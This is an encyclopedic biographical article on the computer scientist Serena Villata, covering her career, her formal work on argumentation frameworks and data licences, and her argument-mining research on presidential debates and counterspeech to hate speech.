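# Serena Villata: career, research and public roles

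## Career from Turin to the Côte d'Azur

Serena Villata is an Italian computer scientist who studies how machines can represent, find, judge and produce arguments. She is a research director at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and heads the MARIANNE research team at I3S, a computer science laboratory in Sophia Antipolis, near Nice. Since November 2025 she has also been scientific director of 3IA Côte d'Azur, an institute for AI research and training at Université Côte d'Azur. She sits on French national committees on digital ethics and AI.

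### Arguments, attacks and supports

In Villata's field, an argument is a claim with one or more reasons for it. For example, two friends are planning a day out, and one suggests taking the train because it is cheaper than driving. The other replies that the train drivers are on strike. This reply is also an argument, and it attacks the first one, meaning that it counts against it. If the first friend adds that parking alone would cost more than two train tickets, this new argument supports the original. The second friend then reads that the strike ended last night. This attacks the argument about the strike, so taking the train is a good idea again.

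An argumentation framework represents such an exchange as a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which. A program uses this record, without the arguments' wording, to work out which arguments a person could reasonably accept together. In the example, "take the train" and "the strike is over" can be accepted together, and "the drivers are on strike" is rejected. Some frameworks also record support between arguments. The method suits situations in which information is incomplete or contradictory. *Toward Artificial Argumentation* (Atkinson, Baroni and colleagues, 2017), an overview of the field that Villata co-wrote, observes that people in such situations often turn to arguments for and against a position.

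Software can argue too. A multi-agent system consists of several interacting programs, called agents, each with its own goals or beliefs. If the two friends left the planning to assistants on their phones, one told to save money and the other to get its user home by six, the assistants would form a small multi-agent system and could settle the matter by exchanging arguments.

All of this assumes that the arguments are already in a form that a program can use. Argument mining is the attempt to put them in that form automatically, by finding claims, reasons and the relations between them in ordinary text or speech. In *Artificial Intelligence at the Service of Society to Analyse Human Arguments*, Villata described a pipeline with two steps. A system first identifies premises (the reasons), claims, attacks and supports, then passes them to a reasoning framework that can detect fallacies and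 inconsistencies. She began her career working on the reasoning step and later worked on both.

### A doctorate in Turin, with Luxembourg close by

Villata studied at the University of Turin. In her curriculum vitae on the transparency site of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research foundation in Trento, she dates her master's degree in computer science from September 2003 to September 2006 and her doctorate from January 1, 2007 to January 29, 2010.

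Villata's first papers were about language. Her website lists a 2007 paper with Leonardo Lesmo and Livio Robaldo on deriving a sentence's meaning from its grammatical structure, and a 2008 paper with Dino Ienco and Cristina Bosco on extracting the patterns in which Italian verbs combine with other words. By 2008, though, most of her papers were about multi-agent systems, and from 2009 about formal argumentation. She returned to text in 2012, when she began publishing with the computational linguist Elena Cabrio.

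There is some doubt about who awarded the doctorate. The form cited above lists only the University of Turin, but Villata entered "University of Torino - University of Luxembourg" for the same dates in another *Curriculum Vitae* at FBK. Neither form gives a thesis title or names a supervisor.

At least nine of the 2008 and 2009 publications on Villata's list have both Guido Boella, of Turin, and Leendert van der Torre, of Luxembourg, as co-authors. *Meta-argumentation modelling I* also has the logician Dov Gabbay, of King's College London, as a co-author. The library records of another 2009 paper, *On the Acceptability of Meta-arguments*, by Boella, van der Torre and Villata, are more informative about her affiliation. The University of Turin's entry lists Boella and Villata at the top and van der Torre only in the full author list further down. Luxembourg's entry gives a Luxembourg affiliation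 for van der Torre and none for Villata.

So Turin was very probably her home university, with Luxembourg as a close partner, and Boella and van der Torre are the likeliest supervisors. It is unclear whether Luxembourg also awarded the degree under a joint doctorate agreement. The partnership continued after her thesis. From 2018, Villata and van der Torre jointly supervised Shohreh Haddadan's doctorate at the University of Luxembourg.

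### Inria, then the CNRS

Both forms are blank between January 2010 and October 2015. Villata spent at least part of that time as a postdoctoral researcher in Sophia Antipolis at Inria, France's national research institute for digital science. *A Socio-Cognitive Model of Trust using Argumentation Theory*, published in 2013, lists Inria as her address. She may well have moved there in 2010 or 2011, since her papers with the Inria researcher Fabien Gandon, on controlling access to data on the web, start in 2011. She kept up her Turin and Luxembourg collaborations from France, writing the trust paper with Boella, Gabbay and van der Torre.

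On October 15, 2015, she became a *chargée de recherche* at the CNRS, the junior of its two grades of tenured researcher. Exactly seven years later she became a *directrice de recherche* ("research director"), a senior grade that does not involve directing the CNRS or any of its departments. Villata equates it with a full professorship on one of the FBK forms. The main difference is that CNRS researchers, unlike professors, do not have to teach.

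She obtained the *habilitation à diriger des recherches* (HDR), the French qualification for supervising doctoral students, before or between the two appointments. Her author profile on The Conversation gives HDR after her title. The profile dates from her years in the junior grade and mentions an appointment of December 2019, so she held the habilitation by October 2022 at the latest. An earlier date is plausible because Villata names herself as director of Tobias Mayer's thesis, defended in December 2020, with Cabrio as co-supervisor, and French universities normally ask thesis directors to hold the habilitation.

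Villata signs some of her papers with four affiliations: Université Côte d'Azur, CNRS, Inria and I3S. The CNRS employs her and sets her grade. I3S is her laboratory, a "mixed research unit" that the CNRS and the university run jointly, so CNRS researchers and university professors work there together. Inria organises its research in project-teams, small groups with a leader and a defined programme, and often forms them jointly with a laboratory such as I3S. This arrangement allows Villata to lead an Inria team while remaining a CNRS employee.

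### From Wimmics to MARIANNE

Older biographies from CCNE, France's national ethics committee for the life sciences and health, and from the Académie des sciences (2021) list her as a member of a different team, Wimmics. Wimmics is also a joint team of Inria and I3S. It mainly studies the web and the data on it, and argumentation was one of its several interests.

The MARIANNE team, whose name comes from "Models and data for computational argumentation in natural language", works only on argumentation. Villata has led it since January 2025, according to Curiosity Club (2025), a network that stages talks by women and invited her to speak in Nice that March. The team probably also began that January. The organisers wrote that most of its members are women, whom Villata chose above all for their expertise. They also said she would speak frankly about requests to fill quotas, which, according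 to their summary, sometimes come at the expense of scientific competence.

3IA Côte d'Azur (2025) names Villata as head of MARIANNE. The English edition of FBK Magazine's *Elena Cabrio* (2026) instead calls Cabrio "head of MARIANNE", but this looks like a translation error, since the Italian edition calls her a member ("membro").

MARIANNE lists three lines of work on its public page. The first is argument mining in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German. The team says existing methods find claims, evidence, attacks and supports but produce graphs too simple for real debates. The second is automatically assessing the quality of arguments, both those a system finds and those it writes. A reply to a false news story, for instance, should be concise and avoid repetition. The third is generating arguments, starting with single components and building up to dialogue with a user. The team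 applies this work to political debate, healthcare, law and social media, and has links with linguists, philosophers, sociologists and lawyers.

### The 3IA chair and the direction of the institute

3IA Côte d'Azur originated in the national AI strategy that President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2018. A report by the mathematician Cédric Villani had recommended a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes, and France set up four, including the one on the Côte d'Azur, according to ActuIA's *Official launch of the AI-Cluster 3IA Côte d'Azur 2030*. The institute started in 2019. It was later one of nine winners of another national call, launched in 2023, and received the "IA-cluster" label in 2024, according to Université Côte d'Azur's *A new team at the helm of 3IA Côte d'Azur* (2025). The university leads the institute, and 3IA Côte d'Azur's *Discovering the members of the consortium*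 (2025) names the CNRS, the local Inria centre, the health research institute Inserm, EURECOM and Skema Business School among its partners. Researchers who hold its chairs stay with their own employers.

Villata has held one of those chairs since July 2019. She had already used its title, "Artificial Argumentation for Humans", for an early-career paper at IJCAI, a leading AI conference (Villata, 2018). On 3IA Côte d'Azur's *Chairholder* page, she describes the aim as machines that can communicate and collaborate with people more effectively. In her view, they have to understand human language, emotions and intentions, and be able to explain their decisions. This programme is much wider than argumentation, and her actual projects are narrower. The clearest link between the programme and her projects is explanation, since a system that gives reasons for a decision is producing an argument.

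A good part of the chair's resources goes to doctoral students. Villata's site lists 17, past and present. The chair supports five, and she co-supervises 11 with Cabrio. Not all are computer scientists. She co-directs one thesis on the economics of fake news with the university's economics faculty and another on fake news as a legal concept with its law faculty.

She was deputy scientific director of the institute from January 2021 until 2025. On November 1, 2025, she succeeded Nicholas Ayache as scientific director. Diana Sebbar, who had been the institute's executive director since it opened, replaced Charles Bouveyron as director the same day.

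### Honours

Inria and the Académie des sciences gave Villata their young researcher prize in November 2021. The €20,000 prize goes to a scientist of any nationality who is under forty, works in a French institution and has made a major contribution to computer science or mathematics. In its prize booklet, the Académie des sciences (2021) cited her work on the automatic analysis of arguments in legal and medical texts, on fallacies in political debates, and on hate speech and disinformation on social networks. It also mentioned her interest in combining formal argumentation with the way people argue, which connects her early and later work.

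Villata later received two smaller awards. At the World AI Cannes Festival in 2022, she received a Women in Tech award in the researcher category. 3IA Côte d'Azur's *Women In Tech Award for Serena Villata* (2022) congratulates her but gives no reason for the choice. On November 21, 2024, the City of Nice gave her a Victoire de la Recherche for a project on natural language argumentation and interaction with AI, according to 3IA Côte d'Azur's *Serena Villata wins Victoire de la Recherche 2024 award* (2024).

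Villata received her largest award on December 9, 2025, five weeks after she became scientific director of 3IA. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds exploratory research for the EU, gave her a Consolidator Grant for her project PANDORA. These grants give mid-career scientists up to €2 million over five years, so hers will fund work until about the end of the decade. There were 349 recipients across all disciplines that year, according to 3IA Côte d'Azur's *Serena Villata awarded ERC Consolidator Grant 2025* (2025). CNRS Sciences informatiques' *Talents CNRS* page lists her among the grant holders in computer science.

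### Service to the field

Villata and the German computer scientist Matthias Thimm organised the first International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation in 2015. The publication list *Serena Villata*, on the aggregator CSAuthors, gives the same year for the descriptions of the competing systems. The entrants were solvers, programs that take an argumentation framework and compute which arguments hold up together. People can do this by hand for small frameworks, but a framework with *n* arguments has 2ⁿ possible sets of arguments. With 20 arguments there are more than a million sets, so checking them one by one soon becomes impractical. The competition let researchers compare solvers on the same problems. Thimm and Villata published a full analysis of the results in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2017.

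Université Côte d'Azur lists Villata as a member of the steering committees of COMMA, the main conference on computational models of argument, and of the European Conference on Argumentation, and as part of JURIX, a foundation for legal knowledge-based systems. She served on the executive committee of IAAIL, the international association for AI and law, for the 2022–2023 term, and was still a member in January 2023 (IAAIL, *Serena Villata (Returning Member-at-large)*, 2023). In 2022 she was first author of a review of the third decade of research in AI and law, written with Kevin Ashley, Trevor Bench-Capon and others.

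## Formal work on arguments and norms

Villata's early papers build on the argumentation framework that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung defined in 1995. Arguments in this framework have no inner structure, so whether one holds depends entirely on the attacks between them.

### Working out which arguments hold

The two friends' conversation about the train can be reduced to three arguments. Let *a* be "the strike ended last night", *b* "the drivers are on strike" and *c* "take the train". Then *a* attacks *b*, and *b* attacks *c*.

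In Dung's calculation, a set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. The set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks it. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible.

Accepted arguments are "in" and rejected ones "out". Nothing attacks *a*, so *a* is in. Because *a* attacks *b*, *b* is out. Only *b* attacks *c*, so *a* defends *c*, and *c* is in too. The accepted set is {*a*, *c*}. The set {*c*} alone is not admissible, because nothing in it attacks *b*.

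This procedure starts from the unattacked arguments and keeps adding whatever they defend. Dung called the result the grounded extension. The method is cautious, so if two arguments attack each other and no other argument attacks either of them, it accepts neither. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is as large as possible, and this example has two, one containing each argument. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

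Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2013), in *Bipolarity in argumentation graphs*, give an example where the grounded, preferred and stable extensions differ. With the arguments relabelled, *p* and *q* attack each other, *q* also attacks *r*, and three arguments attack each other in a ring: *r* attacks *s*, *s* attacks *t* and *t* attacks *r*. The grounded extension is empty. The preferred extensions are {*p*} and {*q*, *s*}, but only {*q*, *s*} is stable, because {*p*} attacks none of the arguments in the ring. In their 2013 paper on trust, Villata and colleagues say that the right choice among these types of extension depends on the application.

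### Turning attacks into arguments

Suppose one of the friends now says, "The strike that ended was at a different rail company." This argument, *e*, denies that *a* counts against *b* without denying *a* itself. It therefore attacks the attack from *a* to *b*, and Dung's framework does not allow attacks on attacks.

One solution is to add a new kind of relation and redefine acceptance. In *Meta-argumentation modelling I*, the 2009 paper mentioned earlier, Boella and colleagues instead applied Dung's theory to itself. They translated the richer framework into an ordinary one whose arguments are about arguments, which they called "flattening".

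The same four authors set out the translation again in the trust paper. Each argument *a* becomes a meta-argument acc(*a*), which reads "argument *a* is accepted". Each attack from *a* to *b* becomes two more meta-arguments: X(*a*,*b*), "this attack is inactive", and Y(*a*,*b*), "this attack is active". Ordinary attacks link them in a chain:

acc(*a*) → X(*a*,*b*) → Y(*a*,*b*) → acc(*b*)

Two intermediate steps are necessary because each attack reverses the status of the next item. With only one, accepting *a* would protect *b*.

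The train example becomes a chain of seven:

acc(*a*) → X(*a*,*b*) → Y(*a*,*b*) → acc(*b*) → X(*b*,*c*) → Y(*b*,*c*) → acc(*c*)

Nothing attacks acc(*a*), so it is in. From there the statuses alternate: X(*a*,*b*) is out, Y(*a*,*b*) is in, acc(*b*) is out, X(*b*,*c*) is in, Y(*b*,*c*) is out and acc(*c*) is in. The last step, "unflattening", keeps only the arguments whose acc version is in, which gives {*a*, *c*} as before.

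The argument *e* can now attack Y(*a*,*b*) through an X and a Y of its own. Once Y(*a*,*b*) is rejected, acc(*b*) is accepted again and acc(*c*) is rejected. The friends can therefore accept that a strike has ended and still conclude that they should not take the train.

Dung's definitions, and the results proved about them, apply unchanged to the translated framework, and a solver written for ordinary frameworks can process it. However, the translated framework is larger. A framework with *n* arguments and *m* attacks becomes one with *n* + 2*m* meta-arguments and 3*m* attacks, so 20 arguments with 50 attacks become 120 meta-arguments with 150 attacks. The number of possible sets rises from 2²⁰ to 2¹²⁰, but this exaggerates the extra work, because the status of each X and Y in a plain translation follows directly from the argument that starts the chain.

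In *Extended Explanatory Argumentation Frameworks*, Dauphin and Cramer extended the early translation, which stopped at attacks on attacks, to attacks nested to any depth. They proved that, under Dung's complete semantics, the result agrees with an independent definition by Pietro Baroni and colleagues. They also found flattening useful for combining several additions to Dung's theory, since the right translation is often easier to see than the right definition of acceptance. But they could not easily flatten the relation "this argument explains that phenomenon", so they left it unchanged.

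Among the co-authors, Boella and van der Torre had already written on the logic of abstract argumentation with Joris Hulstijn, and on coalitions of agents with Villata. Gabbay had studied networks of attack and support with Howard Barringer and John Woods. Villata took the method back to multi-agent systems in her Turin doctoral thesis, *Meta-argumentation for MAS*, whose subtitle lists coalition formation, merging views and dependence networks.

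### What it means to support an argument

Claudette Cayrol and Marie-Christine Lagasquie-Schiex, researchers in Toulouse, had already added support to Dung's theory, calling the result a bipolar argumentation framework. In *Support in Abstract Argumentation*, Boella, Gabbay and colleagues (2010) saw two problems with this approach: it lost admissibility in Dung's sense, and it needed a better account of which new attacks follow from a support. They proposed a translation that avoids both problems. They took no position on whether support is a useful relation, claiming only that it can be modelled without extending Dung's theory.

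They interpret support deductively. If *d* supports *b*, then accepting *d* commits a person to accepting *b*, so anyone who rejects *b* must also reject *d*.

Let *d* be "the drivers are on the third day of their strike". Whoever accepts this has to accept *b*, that the drivers are on strike. So when *a* attacks *b* with the news that the strike has ended, it counts against *d* as well. The technical name for this is a mediated attack. The translation needs one extra meta-argument, Z(*d*,*b*), and runs backwards from the supported argument to the supporter:

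acc(*b*) → Z(*d*,*b*) → acc(*d*)

In the example, acc(*b*) is out, so Z(*d*,*b*) is in and acc(*d*) is out. The accepted arguments are still *a* and *c*. If the news about the strike is false and *a* disappears, then *b* is in, Z(*d*,*b*) is out, *d* is in, and *c* is out. Only acc(*b*) attacks Z(*d*,*b*), so no admissible set can contain *d* without *b*. Since *b* attacks *c*, anyone who accepts *d* has to give up the train.

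A rival reading treats support as necessary, so *b* cannot hold unless *d* does. Suppose *d* is instead "the drivers voted to strike", and they cannot strike without a vote. The news that the strike is over then does not defeat *d*, because the vote still took place, and the accepted arguments become *a*, *c* and *d*. But evidence that there was no vote would defeat *b*.

Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex illustrate the choice with two cases. In the first, Liverpool will win the league if it wins its last match or if Manchester fails to win its own. An injury to Liverpool's best player counts against winning the match but should not automatically count against winning the league, because Manchester could still fail to win. The deductive reading therefore fits. In the second case, somebody plans to light a lamp but the electric meter has failed. The necessary reading fits because the lamp needs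 a working meter, so the failure also counts against lighting the lamp. Saying that *d* deductively supports *b* is the same as saying that *b* is necessary for *d*, so a program can handle both readings by reversing an arrow, once somebody has decided which reading applies.

*Interpretations of Support Among Arguments*, by Yu, Markovich and van der Torre, appeared in a 2020 conference volume that Villata co-edited. It examines a custody dispute in which "the child should live with her mother" and "the child should live with her father" attack each other, and the statement that the father is wealthy supports the second claim. Under the deductive reading of support, the first claim also makes a mediated attack on the statement that he is wealthy. Yu and colleagues concede that this seems counterintuitive, because nobody has given a reason to doubt his wealth.

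They nevertheless call the support clearly deductive, which is questionable. A father's wealth is a reason to give him custody, but a judge who accepts that he is rich need not do so. The 2010 paper could already handle such cases because it also allowed attacks on a support. The argument "money does not decide what is best for a child" could attack the link between wealth and custody without disputing the father's wealth. In the translation, it would attack the Z that stands for that link.

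In *Modelling defeasible and prioritized support in bipolar argumentation* (2012), Villata, Boella and colleagues developed this idea of defeasible support. They also showed how context can make a support stronger than an attack, or the reverse, and applied the model to arguments with internal structure.

Later researchers have disagreed about how widely such models apply. Prakken, a Dutch specialist in AI and law, tested several of them against ASPIC+, a framework that builds arguments out of premises and rules. For bipolar frameworks, he got a positive result only for variants with direct and secondary attacks. In a secondary attack, defeating a supporter also counts against what it supports. He gave counterexamples to variants in which a supporter inherits the attacks of the argument it supports, even when the support is deductive. This inheritance follows from the 2010 model's translation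 and is why accepting *d* rules out the train, so the counterexamples are a serious objection to that model.

In *Representing and Extracting Support via Complement-based Argumentation Frameworks*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon take a view closer to that of Boella and colleagues. They express both necessary and sufficient support through attacks alone, and find the looser, general notion of support problematic. *Encoding higher-order argumentation frameworks with supports to propositional logic systems* (2025) cites the 2010 paper and also uses translation, but into propositional logic.

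### Arguing about who to believe

The trust paper applies these techniques to a criminal trial. One witness suspects a man of killing his boss, but adds that the man's car was broken, so he could not have reached the scene. Another witness calls the first a compulsive liar. This attacks the first witness's credibility, but an ordinary framework records only what people say, not who said it.

Villata and colleagues therefore added meta-arguments of the form "agent *i* is trustable". An argument counts only if a trusted source supports it. If the charge of lying succeeds, the first witness's arguments are rejected unless another trusted source supports them. The model separates sincerity from competence, so a judge can think that a mechanic is honest and still doubt that he can repair that kind of car. A witness also loses credibility when enough accepted arguments defeat what the witness has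 said.

The paper draws on a theory of trust by the cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone. It gives no numerical score for trust, because its authors were more interested in why people trust or distrust a source. The model leaves out subjective uncertainty, which is part of the original theory.

### Combining data licences

At Inria, Villata also worked on a practical problem with norms: how to determine what users may do when a web application combines data from several publishers, each with its own licence. Villata and Gandon (2012) argued in *Licenses Compatibility and Composition in the Web of Data* that unclear terms discourage people from reusing data, which in turn discourages others from publishing it.

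Villata and her colleagues then expressed licences in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. *A deontic logic semantics for licenses composition in the web of data* (Rotolo, Villata and Gandon, 2013) describes a method that represents each licence as a set of such clauses, checks which clauses are compatible, and returns those that can go into a composite licence. *One License to Compose Them All* (Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues, 2013) proposes and evaluates a version that generates a composite licence compliant with the originals and offers publishers a choice of strategies for combining the clauses.

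Two of these strategies take their names from logic. OR-composition keeps a clause if at least one of the licences contains it, and AND-composition keeps it only if all of them do. To be usable, a composite licence must also be free of conflicts, so it cannot permit or require an act that it forbids.

Suppose that a city publishes bus timetables under the Creative Commons licence CC BY, which allows any use as long as the user credits the source. A research group publishes air quality readings under CC BY-NC, which is similar but forbids commercial use. A developer wants to combine the two in a single dataset. In simplified form, the clauses combine like this:

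| Clause | CC BY | CC BY-NC | OR-composition | AND-composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and share | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Adapt | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Credit the source | obligatory | obligatory | obligatory | obligatory |
| Use commercially | permitted | forbidden | conflict | no clause |

Neither strategy is enough alone. OR-composition both permits and forbids commercial use. AND-composition leaves it unmentioned, so a user might assume that selling the dataset is fine and breach the research group's licence. The safe solution is to keep the prohibition and drop the permission, because a person who never sells the data breaks neither licence. It makes sense here to use AND for permissions and OR for obligations and prohibitions, which produces the terms of CC BY-NC.

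If the timetables were under CC BY-SA, no licence would work for an adapted dataset. CC BY-SA requires anyone who shares an adaptation to use the same licence or a compatible one, and CC BY-NC is not compatible because it forbids commercial use. The developer would have to keep the datasets separate or ask one of the publishers for permission.

All of this treats "commercial use" as a single proposition that is either true or false. The licence defines it by what the use is primarily intended for, and people can disagree about whether a free app with advertisements or a university project with a corporate sponsor qualifies. It may also be unclear whether placing two datasets side by side creates an adaptation. The logic can be used to work out what follows from each answer, but not to decide which answer is right. Yu and colleagues recall Philip Leith's similar warning about legal software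 in general, that the programmer's interpretation of a law is always premature because the authority to interpret it belongs to the courts.

The collaboration seems to have grown over the three papers. Gandon, whose field is the web and its data, took part from the start. Antonino Rotolo, of the University of Bologna, joined when the work moved to deontic logic, and Guido Governatori, then at the Australian research centre NICTA, joined for the version that the team evaluated.

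Villata kept working with several of these collaborators. She wrote a 2017 paper with Gandon and Governatori on publishing legal requirements as linked data, and worked with Governatori, Rotolo and Régis Riveret on dialogues about moral theories (2018) and about the best legislation (2019). In 2019, she returned to Dung's framework with van der Torre, Beishui Liao and Nir Oren to study norms with different priorities.

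## Finding arguments in text with Elena Cabrio

All the methods above start from arguments already identified and written down. Since 2012, Villata has worked on automating that step, mostly with the computational linguist Elena Cabrio. Cabrio co-wrote ten of the twelve papers Villata lists for 2023.

Cabrio is a full professor at Université Côte d'Azur and a member of MARIANNE. She earned a degree in language sciences in Turin in 2006, the year Villata finished her master's there, as Cabrio recounts in *PhD Story*. She then completed a doctorate at FBK in Trento on the automatic analysis of meaning, spent three years as a postdoctoral researcher at Inria in Sophia Antipolis, and became an associate professor in Nice in 2015. She obtained her habilitation in October 2020 and received a 3IA chair of her own, on AI and natural language, according to her university profile.

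### Linking statements in online debates

Cabrio and Villata were both at Inria when they proposed a tool to help people who join an online debate late see which arguments still stand. The tool, described in *Combining Textual Entailment and Argumentation Theory for Supporting Online Debates Interactions* (Cabrio and Villata, 2012), relies on textual entailment, which holds between two texts when a typical reader would infer the second from the first. Their longer paper from the same year, *Natural Language Arguments*, explains why they needed both of their fields. Software for recognising entailment can link statements to each other but cannot work out which to accept, while argumentation theory offers a way to calculate which to accept but no way to extract arguments from ordinary prose.

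An older approach was to translate sentences into logical formulas and run a theorem prover on them. Cabrio and Villata decided against this because everyday language is too vague and ambiguous to translate reliably, and because a prover rejects inferences that are plausible but not certain, which people make all the time in online debates.

One of their examples comes from Debatepedia, an online encyclopedia of arguments for and against various proposals. In shortened form, the debate runs:

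- *H*: Using a mobile phone while driving is a public hazard.
- *T1*: Research shows that drivers on the phone brake more slowly than other drivers, and do worse than drunk ones.
- *T2*: Calling from a traffic jam to say you will be late reduces stress, so you drive less aggressively.
- *T3*: Drivers should keep to the speed limit anyway, arrive late and apologise then.

The program compares each statement with the one it responds to. It should find that *T1* entails *H*, that *T2* contradicts *H* and that *T3* contradicts *T2*. For this step, Cabrio and Villata used EDITS, an open-source package that measures how different two texts are. The more similar they are, the more likely EDITS is to label the pair an entailment.

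In the version they used, distance depends on shared vocabulary. For example, without small words and word endings, "drivers on phones brake slowly" has four words, "phones distract drivers" has three, and they have two in common. Their cosine similarity is 2/√(4 × 3), or about 0.58, which gives a distance of 0.42. EDITS learns from labelled examples where to put the cut-off between entailment and contradiction.

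This is a crude test. "Phones are a hazard" and "phones are not a hazard" have nearly the same words and opposite meanings. The distance is also the same in both directions, although entailment usually holds in only one.

The program then turns each contradiction into an attack and each entailment into a support, and uses Dung's method to compute which arguments are accepted. In their experiments, Cabrio and Villata treat support as deductive, as in the 2010 paper, so an attack on *H* also counts against *T1*. Here *T3* defeats *T2* and nothing attacks *T3*, so *H*, *T1* and *T3* are accepted.

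To test the method, they trained EDITS on 100 pairs of statements from Debatepedia and ran it on another 100, all on new topics. EDITS labelled 67% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 62% for counting overlapping words and 55% for always answering "entailment". EDITS did worst on contradictions, missing 40% of them.

Only some of these mistakes change the outcome of the debate. If EDITS labels *T2* as supporting *H*, the result stays the same, because *T3* still defeats *T2* and nothing attacks *H*. But if it labels *T3* as supporting *T2*, the outcome is reversed, because *T2* survives and defeats both *H* and *T1*.

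The program gave 75% of the arguments the right status. It accepted 76% of the arguments that should have been accepted, and 74% of those it accepted were correct. Cabrio and Villata acknowledged that errors from the first step carry over into the second, but considered the results good enough to continue.

The experiment was easier than the real task. Debatepedia's contributors had already separated the arguments and sorted them into pro and con, so the program did not have to find them in running text. Every pair was also related, whereas many comments in a real forum neither support nor contradict each other. "Accepted" means only that nobody has successfully countered the argument so far. If nobody has replied to the latest comment, the program accepts it, however weak it is.

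### Fifty years of presidential debates

In *Yes, we can!*, Haddadan, Cabrio and Villata (2019) worked on finding arguments in continuous speech. They collected transcripts of 39 televised debates between candidates for US president and vice-president, from Kennedy and Nixon in 1960 to Clinton and Trump in 2016. The transcripts contain 34,013 sentences and about 676,000 words.

Three experts wrote guidelines, and three other annotators used them to mark claims and premises. In 1976, Jimmy Carter claimed to know the capabilities and limits of atomic power, and his premise was that he had worked as a nuclear engineer. The corpus has 16,087 claims and 13,434 premises. Claims outnumber premises because candidates often give no reason for what they say.

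The annotators found the work difficult. On 19 debates that all three annotated, they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sentence contained an argument, but only 63% of the time on the type of component. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.57 for the first question and 0.4 for the second, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Components are hard to classify because the same words can state a claim or give a reason for one. When Barack Obama said that John McCain's mortgage plan could be a giveaway to banks, he was giving a reason for opposing it, but on its own the sentence looks like a claim.

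Haddadan and her colleagues then trained several programs to answer the same two questions about each sentence. They measured success with the F-score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of the program's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it finds).

| Method | Argument or not | Claim or premise |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the commoner answer | 0.551 | 0.35 |
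| Support vector machine, words only | 0.737 | 0.643 |
| Support vector machine, all features | 0.823 | 0.651 |
| Feed-forward neural network, all features | 0.800 | 0.640 |
| LSTM neural network | 0.843 | 0.673 |

A support vector machine learns a boundary between two classes, here from features such as word frequency, grammar and sentiment. The LSTM network, which reads the words in order, did slightly better without these hand-picked features.

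The LSTM averaged 0.843, but it scored 0.913 on sentences with an argument and only 0.547 on those without, mistaking more than half of the latter for arguments. Human annotators scored 0.87 and 0.75 on the same two classes. The programs tended to misclassify sentences that used argumentative words for other purposes, such as "So what should we do?"

The LSTM's result for claims and premises is less certain. The paper reports an average that is lower than both its score for claims (0.829) and its score for premises (0.710), which is impossible, so at least one of the three figures is wrong.

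The programs labelled whole sentences, although some contain both a claim and a premise, and did not use the rest of the debate as context. They also did not predict attack and support relations between arguments, so their output was not enough to compute which arguments to accept. Cabrio and Villata had worked on predicting these relations with Stefano Menini and Sara Tonelli in 2018, using material from the Kennedy–Nixon campaign.

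The team next looked for fallacies in the debates. In *Fallacious Argument Classification in Political Debates*, Goffredo and colleagues (2022) marked 1,628 fallacies in 31 debates. They sorted these into six types, including personal attacks, slippery slopes and appeals to emotion, and found that information about argument components and relations helped a program tell the types apart. In 2023 they moved on to finding where each fallacy begins and ends in a transcript.

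Other groups now use the corpus, which has grown to 44 debates, the latest from 2020. La Cava, Monea and Greco (2026), in *Who Argues What?*, added labels for the people, places, parties and events that candidates mention. They first corrected some misplaced or duplicate annotations and restored wording that no longer matched the transcripts. They then trained language models to mark arguments and names together, which improved the combined F-score by 27.3% over the best system that handled them one after the other.

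### Safety guardrails and replies to hate speech

Counterspeech is a reply to hate speech that uses facts and arguments instead of insults. Language models can write it, but they often do little more than call the message hateful. *Is Safer Better?* (Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Côte d'Azur group and FBK, tested whether safety guardrails were partly responsible.

They used one model, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, a small open model from 2023. They chose it because it appeared to have had no safety training. It gave unsafe answers to 64 of 113 deliberately unsafe prompts, compared with 20 for the next version. They could therefore switch a guardrail on and off, in the form of a short standing instruction to be respectful and truthful, avoid harmful or prejudiced content and promote fairness.

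The hate speech came from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The team selected 227 messages that contained at least one premise and a conclusion. They asked the model to answer each message as a whole, or to focus on its hateful part, its weakest part or the stereotype it implied. Replies could be no longer than two sentences.

Seventeen volunteers then rated 285 message-reply pairs from 1 to 5. One rating was for cogency, meaning how many reasons a reply gave and how sound they were. Replies averaged 3.04 for cogency with the guardrail and 3.38 without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). The volunteers found both sets about equally polite and suitable, and an automatic safety check gave them nearly the same score.

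| What the reply attacked | Cogency with guardrail | Cogency without |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful part | 3.06 | 3.29 |
| Weakest part | 3.03 | 3.22 |
| Implied stereotype | 3.27 | 3.48 |
| Whole message | 2.78 | 3.53 |

The gap is about 0.2 points when the model had a specific target and about 0.75 when it did not. Only the larger gap is statistically significant on its own. So the guardrail seems to have harmed replies most when the model had no target and often defaulted to phrases such as "we should strive to". Bonaldi and her colleagues conclude that attacking a specific part of a message produces better replies, but for cogency this holds only with the guardrail. Without it, replies to the whole message scored highest.

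The study is good evidence about this model and this instruction, but weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable and learn their safety behaviour mainly in training. The volunteers were not experts, and their agreement was only fair to moderate. All the messages were in English and came from one forum. Bonaldi and her colleagues do not recommend removing guardrails, and they want a person to check automatic counterspeech before anyone posts it.

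The result may not carry over to related tasks either. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, a study by a different group, found that models with strong safety training detected hate speech more accurately than "uncensored" ones.

A convincing reply also needs facts, and the volunteers had rated most of the 2024 replies as uninformative. In *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*, Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025) therefore gave models a library of 32,792 documents from the United Nations and the European Union. For each hateful message, a search program picks the three most relevant paragraphs, and a language model summarises them and uses the summaries to write a reply of at most two sentences. The team compared three search methods and four small models, including GPT-4o-mini and a newer Mistral.

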